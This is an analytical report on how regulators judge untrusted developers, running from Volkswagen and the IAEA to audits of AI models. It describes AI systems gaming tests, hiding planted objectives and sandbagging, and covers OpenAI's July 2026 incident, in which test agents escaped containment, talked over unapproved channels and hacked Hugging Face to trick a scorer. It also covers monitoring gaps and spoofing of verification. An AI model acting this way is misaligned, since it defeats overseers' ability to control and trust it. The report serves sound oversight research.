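American law requires carmakers to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their vehicles meet emissions standards. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the standards in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, gives a range of 10 to 40 times and reports that nearly half a million cars were involved.

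Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the emissions test. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. When these readings matched the federal test procedure, the software turned the emission controls fully on. The rest of the time, the controls were much less effective.

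In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, questioned the cars' emissions on the road. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that emissions were high in both older cars and newer ones with a different clean-up technology, so a single faulty part was an unlikely explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted the deception, and the EPA issued a notice of violation on the 18th.

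Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars in conditions the company had not prepared for, without having to judge its character. That supports design-based assessment, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Anyone could obtain the cars without Volkswagen's permission, and an instrument could measure the pollutant. The cars also exceeded the limit in all normal driving, so a few trips were enough to reveal a problem. If the cheat had operated on only one drive in 10,000, the road tests would probably have missed it.

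A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave like these cars, whether or not its developer intended it. A dishonest developer could also train a model to misbehave only when a user types a secret phrase. Testing the model in ordinary use would reveal the first kind of deception but almost never the second.

### Huawei's source code

Unlike the emissions researchers, British inspectors of Huawei's telecommunications equipment had access to the manufacturer's source code. They worked at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which Huawei had set up jointly with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. An Oversight Board reported each year on whether the centre's work had dealt with the risks to national security.

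The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board's report on 2017–18, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, could give "only limited assurance" on the same point. The centre had done its technical work properly, and that work had exposed new risks in British networks and long-term difficulties in managing them.

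The next report, in March 2019, was harsher. The board identified "serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence", according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). It did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Caixin Global's *Huawei Risks Come from Poor Design, Not State Interference, U.K. Watchdog Finds* (2019) adds that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised in 2018. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) later credited Huawei with fixing some specific faults, including circuit boards that contained a component no longer in mainstream support. But the centre still found problems that showed no overall improvement in software quality during 2020.

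The inspectors also had to establish that the code they read was the code in the network. A compiler and other tools translate source code into a *binary*, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. To check that a binary came from a given source, an inspector can repeat the translation and compare the two files. Engineers call a match *binary equivalence*. But the same source produces a different file if the builder used another version of the compiler, another setting or another copy of a shared library. Even a date stamp can change the result. A mismatch may therefore mean that somebody tampered with the product, or only that the inspector used the wrong compiler. To rule out innocent causes, the manufacturer has to know exactly which tools it used and be able to use them again, and a manufacturer with disorganised engineering may not. The board was still recording progress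 on binary equivalence in 2021.

The 2019 report did not show that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors, meaning secret ways in, although Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said it did (Huawei, 2019). The board had said that it did not attribute the defects it found to the Chinese state, which is not evidence that no backdoor exists. A deliberate security hole would also be easy to hide in software with many accidental ones, because it would look like another mistake. The report did not prove that Huawei was spying either. The British government spent years reading the code and learned more about Huawei's competence than about whether the company was loyal to someone else.

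AI inspectors could check more easily than the engineers at HCSEC that the deployed system is the one they examined, because they can compare digital fingerprints of the weights. But weights are much harder to read than source code, so even complete access would leave them worse off than those engineers.

### When the FDA stops reviewing the science

Since 1991, the FDA has had a formal policy for dealing with companies that have lied to it. The policy, now called the Application Integrity Policy, applies when an applicant tries to subvert a review, for example by submitting a fraudulent application, making untrue statements about material facts or bribing an official. FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* extends it beyond drugs to medical devices, biological products, and food and colour additives.

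FDA then checks whether the data in the affected applications are valid, and this check takes priority over the scientific review. FDA uses the model letter in its *AIP Procedures* to tell the company that it will defer substantive review of the company's pending and new applications. It can make an exception if continuing is clearly in the interest of public health. The original notice, FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), sets out corrective actions a company can take to restore the agency's confidence in its integrity. FDA publishes the names of firms whose applications it has stopped reviewing or whose approvals it is moving to withdraw.

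The policy applies whether or not the company's drug works, because the company ran the trials and a reviewer cannot learn anything about a drug from invented numbers.

Doubt about the company's honesty quickly weakens evidence about its product. Suppose safe products pass an honest trial 90% of the time and unsafe ones 9% of the time. If the company always reports truthfully, a reported pass is ten times as likely for a safe product as for an unsafe one. If there is a 20% chance that the company would report a pass whatever happened, the ratio falls to about 3.4. At 50% it falls to about 1.7, which is very weak evidence. Even if honest trials never made a mistake, a 20% chance of fabrication would limit the ratio to five.

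An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule and stop considering a developer's safety cases once it had caught the developer falsifying a result. The FDA cannot cheaply repeat a clinical trial, but an AI regulator with a copy of the weights could rerun many tests itself, and the developer's honesty would matter much less for those tests. The rule would have the most effect on evidence that nobody else can reproduce, such as incident reports, the history of a training run, or the company's account of how its own staff use the model.

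The policy also depends on proof of misconduct. The FDA does not try to predict which companies with clean records are likely to lie.

### Counting plutonium, and judging states

Arms inspectors start with less trust than any of these regulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its main method is accountancy. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), inspectors quantify and track all the nuclear material in a country, and monitor it between visits with seals, cameras and devices that reveal tampering. If the agency thinks its information is insufficient, it may call for a special inspection.

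At a single plant, the inspectors add the material that arrived during the year to the opening stock, then subtract what left and what remains. The result should be zero, but it rarely is, because every measurement has an error. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 10 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Cameras and seals help to detect removals that the measurements could miss, and inspectors can use all of these methods without judging the country's government.

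With this method, inspectors can only count what they know about. For two decades the IAEA concentrated on declared material at declared sites, one site at a time. Iraq meanwhile ran a hidden nuclear programme that came to light in 1991, and every measurement at the declared sites could have been accurate without revealing it.

The IAEA has since developed a *state-level concept*, in which it considers a country as a whole when deciding how to inspect it. In a report clarifying the concept for member states, the IAEA (2014) presented it as a way to keep its conclusions sound as its task grew more complex, and said the concept remained within the existing legal framework.

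Russia objected to the new concept. The Russian diplomat Grigory Berdennikov recalled that inspections had once been the same for all states with the same legal obligations, whatever their alliances or political system. He complained that the agency's staff would now set the frequency and intensity of inspections for each state, based on "State-specific factors" and all relevant information, including information from third parties. *Lexical History of the State-level Concept* (2021) refers to "toxic elements" in the debate that followed, including challenges to the IAEA's objectivity. The dispute continues. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, Gevorgyan (2026) interviewed the former IAEA official Tariq Rauf on subjects that included objectivity and political pressure.

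Berdennikov's objection has some force. The third parties are often foreign intelligence services, which can be mistaken and may have their own reasons for accusing a rival. A country can open its plants and produce its accounts, but it has no similar way to disprove a general suspicion about its character. An inspectorate that seems to favour some countries may also lose the cooperation it depends on.

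His alternative relies on identical inspections of declared sites, which failed in Iraq. Inspectors could reduce the conflict by using facts about the state only to decide where to look, and basing the verdict on what they measure there. The EU's aviation agency does something similar when it inspects designs less closely if the company has a good record. This approach is a weaker safeguard for hidden sites, because inspectors have nothing to measure until somebody tells them where to go.

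### What proposals for AI treaties borrow

If countries ever agree to limit AI, they will probably want to check each other's compliance. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, developed a framework for this by modifying one that the IAEA uses. Most of them work at RAND, an American research organisation. They would account for the use of AI chips much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium, and they divide the job into four parts:

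| What inspectors must verify | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Declared models and outputs came from the declared process | A state trains a large model and declares it as a small one |
| Declared models, data and code have the required properties | A declared model fails a required test for help with biological weapons |
| Known data centres have no unexplained use | A declared data centre runs a secret training project at night |
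| No large data centres or collections of chips are hidden | A state builds a data centre inside a disused factory |

The last two deal with the problem that Iraq revealed. A cheating state will choose the violation that is easiest to conceal, so inspection is only as strong as its weakest part, as Baker and colleagues point out. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, the state will build the hidden data centre and have a 30% chance of being caught.

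Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to collect the evidence, and three of them involve machines. Chips could have built-in security features that record their activity. Devices on the network could intercept data passing between chips. Sensors could measure a data centre's power use so that inspectors could estimate how much computing it did, while trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work to check the declared result. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying by national intelligence agencies.

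Rerunning the work raises the same difficulty as matching Huawei's code to its products. Large AI computations do not always give exactly the same result twice, even on the same kind of chip, so a small discrepancy may not mean that anyone cheated. Baker and colleagues consider ways to control this variation. They also list spoofing as an open problem, because a state could design code and data to pass a partial rerun.

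Accounting for chips has its own margin of error. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors can explain 95% of its computing over 90 days. The unexplained 5% equals what 500 chips could do in that time. This is one reason the proposal covers only large projects, those that use thousands of advanced chips for months. A state could break a rule about small models without inspectors detecting it from the accounts.

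Hardware can't yet verify a treaty by itself, so in the near term a treaty would depend heavily on personnel. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheater could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them, while the methods that rely on people could start with little preparation. How well those would work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. This kind of developer-based assessment differs from asking whether a government is trustworthy, because the inspectors would assume that the government might cheat and look for an engineer willing to report it.

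Other proposals combine older treaties in similar ways. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes language from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which each side monitored the other with its own satellites and sensors and promised not to interfere with the other's. The drafters did not think this would be enough for AI, so they added channels for internal reporting based on the IAEA's rules. They also noticed that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects informants from retaliation by their own governments.

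Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they argue that greater access, including physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for the missing technology. The obstacle is then political rather than technical, since a country has to let the inspectors in.

The nuclear comparison has limits. Detectors at a border can find nuclear material because it is radioactive, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips give off no such signal. The nuclear system also took decades to build and still has significant gaps. Baker and colleagues say that verifying compliance with a rule does not establish that the rule makes anyone safer, and Hibbard's 2003 draft had the same problem.

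### Auditing models with planted secrets

Researchers can test how well inspectors detect a dishonest builder by playing the builder themselves. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Auditors did worse in a similar exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues. They looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests, but could not identify them from the models' answers alone.

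Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a set of 56 models and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model had a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, one withheld information from users who might harm animals, and another gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic.

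The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models then tended to confess when asked, which a truly deceptive model would not do, so the researchers trained them to stop, again in two ways. The milder method showed the model examples of good concealment, and the stricter one also penalised it for confessing. Combining the 14 behaviours with both pairs of methods produced 56 models.

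The auditing agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model for a limited time, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and summaries of tests by another auditing program | 30.9% |
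| Chat, and a helper that had the model continue pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that had the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that forced the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and adjustment of the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked without using the model's internals. They relied on a gap in its training, since the researchers had trained the model to hide its behaviour only when it spoke as an assistant. For instance, when asked to write a user's message instead, the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The agent usually identified the favouritism from these messages.

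White-box tools helped with some models. Using ordinary chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs, but it succeeded in eight when it could also see a list of concepts active inside the model. Trying to make models more honest led them to report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. In other cases, the agent saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

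The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, and with those models hardly any tool did better than ordinary chat. A dishonest developer would choose the second method, or one even harder to detect.

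These rates allow a rough estimate of how much a clean audit should reassure a regulator. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would find half of such objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If it would find 22% of them, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

Real auditors might do better or worse than this. A stronger agent with more time would probably find more, and the agents of late 2026 are much stronger than Haiku 4.5. But the agent in this test started with the information that every model had a hidden behaviour, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by brief extra training may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic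 assumptions, that a builder can plant some flaws that no inspector could feasibly detect.

### American tests of Chinese models

Governments already inspect AI models whose developers they do not trust. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. Most of these models are *open-weight*, meaning the developer publishes the weights, so CAISI can test them without the developer's help.

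NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading claims associated with the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did.

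The inspector in this case was not neutral either. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates". A reader in another country might reasonably discount the findings, although anyone with the published weights can try to repeat the public parts of the tests.

CAISI's later work includes some protection against bias. When it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, it committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones DeepSeek did well on. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek's figures showed the model matching American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026), whose benchmarks included some unpublished ones, put it about eight months behind. The same evaluation favored DeepSeek on price, finding V4 cheaper to use than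 a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

The gap between two months and eight does not show that DeepSeek lied. A company can report accurate scores from benchmarks chosen to suit it, and a model may do better on public questions because they were in its training data. An evaluator with its own secret questions doesn't need to find out which of these happened.

The evaluations have also measured what models refuse to do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this Chinese model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused in ten test tasks that told it to develop working attacks. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI warns that these results understate the risk, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

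Even governments sometimes had limited access. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before the planned release of its weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only a selection of tests, all about cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

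None of these evaluations could rule out a secret trigger. CAISI asked the models thousands of questions, and a model with a hidden instruction would answer them normally unless one happened to contain the trigger. The tests also couldn't establish why a model behaved as it did. In an evaluation published in December 2025, CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and about 7% in English. Its developer may have trained it to do this, or it may have learned the claims from Chinese text. A user gets the same answers in either case, but a government trying to predict how the company's next model will behave would want to know the cause.

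Tests of published models also provide no evidence about models that a company or state keeps private. Baker and colleagues give the example of a large disinformation operation run on a model that no outsider has seen.

The British inspectors had difficulty matching code to equipment, and a similar problem arises here. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It did not test the service Z.ai sells over the internet, and said that doing so might give different results, particularly on security and safeguards. Z.ai could change the weights, filters or instructions on its servers at any time, and could keep a copy of whatever customers typed. A government agency that downloads the model can check that its file is the one CAISI examined and run it on a computer with no outside connection. If the agency sends its documents to Z.ai's servers instead, CAISI's tests give it no assurance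 about what happens to them there.

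## Whether a developer's competence and good faith can be measured

Customers who use a model on its developer's servers have to rely on the developer, as do regulators who read the developer's incident reports. An assessor could check whether that reliance is justified by looking at what the developer says it intends, whether it keeps its promises, and how well it does difficult work. A developer may do well on one and badly on another. Its managers may sincerely want to be safe but run poor security, or they may run excellent security but drop a promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

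### Stated intentions

Statements of intent are easy to collect, but careful and careless developers make much the same ones. If 95% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones say that safety comes first, hearing a developer say it should barely change an assessor's estimate of how careful that developer is. A statement is more informative if a careless developer would lose something by making it.

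AI companies can endorse the recent calls for a pause in AI development, sincerely or not, and carry on as before. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of company ratings from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, describes several of these calls. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But they would stop only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The proposals do not define what would start or end the pause, or who would decide.

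Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down in a September 2026 essay. METR, which was studying Anthropic from the inside at the time, concluded in November that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding doesn't make him insincere, because he had asked the whole industry to slow down, but nobody could have worked out Anthropic's pace from his essay.

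### Promises to the White House

An assessor can compare a company's promise with its later conduct if the promise is specific and the conduct is visible. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* with 16 companies that made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and reporting what their models can and cannot do.

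The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Their initial scores agreed in 363 of 480 cases, and the whole team discussed the rest. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the mean score was 53.3%.

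A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its word. It does not prove that the company broke it, since most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish evidence. This matters most for security, where eleven companies scored zero for protecting their weights and none got full marks. (The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, and its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) A company with good security may keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. But for each security point, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably say more.

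Some points were easy to earn. Companies averaged 92.2% on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, partly because many of them generate neither and passed automatically. All 16 got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which also helps them promote their products. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. Wang, Huang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if other conduct contradicted it, because a promise to protect children is too vague to establish what would break it.

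The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The members may behave better, or they may only be better at documenting what they do. The Forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. A study of published documents can't separate the two explanations, so the researchers recommend that each future commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Companies might then report on their progress six months later.

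### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was more specific than the White House commitments. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy said this system implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

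On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that left out the pledge. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also wrote that it had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold, but often could not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Anthropic added that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

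Anthropic wrote that federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that judged it "currently not possible" to protect model weights against the most capable attackers. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

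Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls nonbinding, and promises to grade its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances, although Anthropic said in February that this requirement did not apply to its models at the time.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, since by Anthropic's account the old policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic also announced and explained the change before reaching the highest levels, which is evidence of its candour.

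In 2023, Anthropic hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies and that governments would act once the dangers were clear. Its pledge depended on these hopes in practice, although Anthropic did not state this in the pledge. Anthropic dropped it as models were approaching the thresholds and the safeguards were becoming harder to provide, which is when the public would have needed it. An assessor should therefore give less weight to a promise that the company has not yet found difficult to keep.

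An assessor who checks a company only against its current policy will miss such a change. Anthropic could have complied fully with its policy both the day before and the day after the pledge disappeared. Anthropic does keep earlier versions online, with marked-up comparisons for many of them, including three further revisions between April and May 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally.

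### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute rates companies on more than their promises. For the ratings published in July 2026, its staff collected material on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, using company documents, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six areas.

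| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Meta came fourth with a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. All three leading companies did best on sharing information and worst on existential safety, which covers their plans and research for controlling AI that might match or exceed human abilities.

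The institute describes only one of the six areas, current harms, as being about demonstrated outcomes, and that area counts for a sixth of the overall score. Even there, much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which the institute says probably understate the real harm. In the information sharing area, the institute grades disclosure directly, including whether a company publishes the instructions it gives its models and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

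The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It has difficulty distinguishing companies that do little safety work from those that disclose little about it. It can't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. It may also undervalue safety culture. Its grades are therefore useful for comparing companies' public commitments, but much less useful for predicting which company will have an accident.

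When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, OpenAI led the field in risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. Five weeks later, OpenAI lost control of one of its evaluations. The risk assessment indicators covered what a company tested and who checked the results, but not whether it could run a dangerous test safely. The institute's detailed comments were a better guide to this risk. The institute had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before using models widely, and OpenAI's D+ for existential safety partly reflected how it monitored models inside the company.

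External auditors could check some of what the institute takes on trust. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire such auditors.

Another possibility is to rate companies by testing their models. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a public tracker in late 2026 that covers 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, but another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading. One company's models can differ too much for a single grade to describe them all.

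GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate is encouraging, because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company a few months earlier while trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem, or the newer model may be better at recognising when it is being tested. In either case, a regulator can't learn from the rate how OpenAI supervises models it hasn't released.

### OpenAI's handling of the July breach

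In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could find and exploit security flaws. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it, outside investigators told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

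OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how containment failed. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and had tested the isolation, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. Even good engineers can miss such flaws. But OpenAI had also evaluated the models without many of the safeguards it gives its customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. That is a reasonable way to measure ability, but it left OpenAI more dependent on the isolation.

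OpenAI's oversight of these tests was weaker than it needed to be. It already had programs that read its models' written reasoning and flagged misbehaviour, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved that system with the benefit of hindsight, so the version it had in July might have done worse.

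OpenAI also missed or misjudged several warnings. The dates below come from its own account, Forlini, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents communicating through an unapproved channel and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July security incident did not know how significant this was |
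| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team made repairs and the tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | The agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | The monitoring systems did not alert the researchers running the test |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
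| 19–21 July | Another alert led to an investigation | OpenAI stopped the tests, found that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly |

People at OpenAI saw signs of the problem about six weeks before the attack, but nobody who could stop the tests connected them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) therefore finds significant gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who may stop or restart a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

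OpenAI's training and choice of tasks contributed too. During one training run, agents increasingly looked for ways around the limits of their environment, and OpenAI's scoring sometimes rewarded them for it. Of the 898 tasks in the July test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken task or stop safely, which it had not done well enough before. It concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

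Tests of released models would have missed most of this. The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a regulator who tested only models awaiting release would not have seen it. Even testing that model might not have revealed the danger. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software. An inspector who tested a model this way could have recorded a very low rate of misbehaviour while the same model, with fewer safeguards, was dangerous inside the company. Testing models also could not have shown that staff would receive a warning on 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

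Model tests provided one useful warning. In June, METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, and found more cheating than in any other public model tested the same way. A regulator who saw that result would have had good reason to ask how OpenAI contained its models during tests.

The public evidence about OpenAI's management comes mostly from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so they did not independently investigate the warnings of May and June. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say that, apart from noted redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, which is reassuring about the week they studied. METR has since called for independent investigators to get complete records, the models themselves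 and interviews with staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's admissions are still fairly credible, because a company has little reason to claim falsely that its own staff ignored an alarm.

### What an incident says about competence

Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reports. If several leading companies made similar mistakes, an incident at one of them is weaker evidence that the company is unusually careless and stronger evidence that the industry did not know how to contain these tests.

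The number of known incidents also depends on how hard companies look and whether they tell anyone. A developer that keeps few records may never learn that its agents attacked someone. Marking companies down for each incident they disclose would give them another reason not to look. The details of an incident are more useful than the count. An assessor can ask how long the company took to notice, who had the authority to stop the activity, and whether the same fault happened again.

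A clean record over a short period is weak evidence. Suppose a well-run developer has a 10% chance of a serious incident each year and a badly run one has a 30% chance. The chance of a year without an incident is 90% for the well-run developer and 70% for the badly run one, so one clean year hardly distinguishes them. Over five years the chances fall to 59% and 17%, which makes a clean record about 3.5 times as likely for the well-run developer. These rates are invented, but the real ones would have to differ a great deal for a year or two to be enough to tell the developers apart. AI developers also change their models, methods and staff so often that their record from five years ago may describe a very different organisation.

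### Whether rules about management work

Other industries have more companies and longer records, so researchers can measure whether rules about management have any effect. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied management-based rules in state programmes for preventing toxic pollution. Plants under these rules cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did, and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

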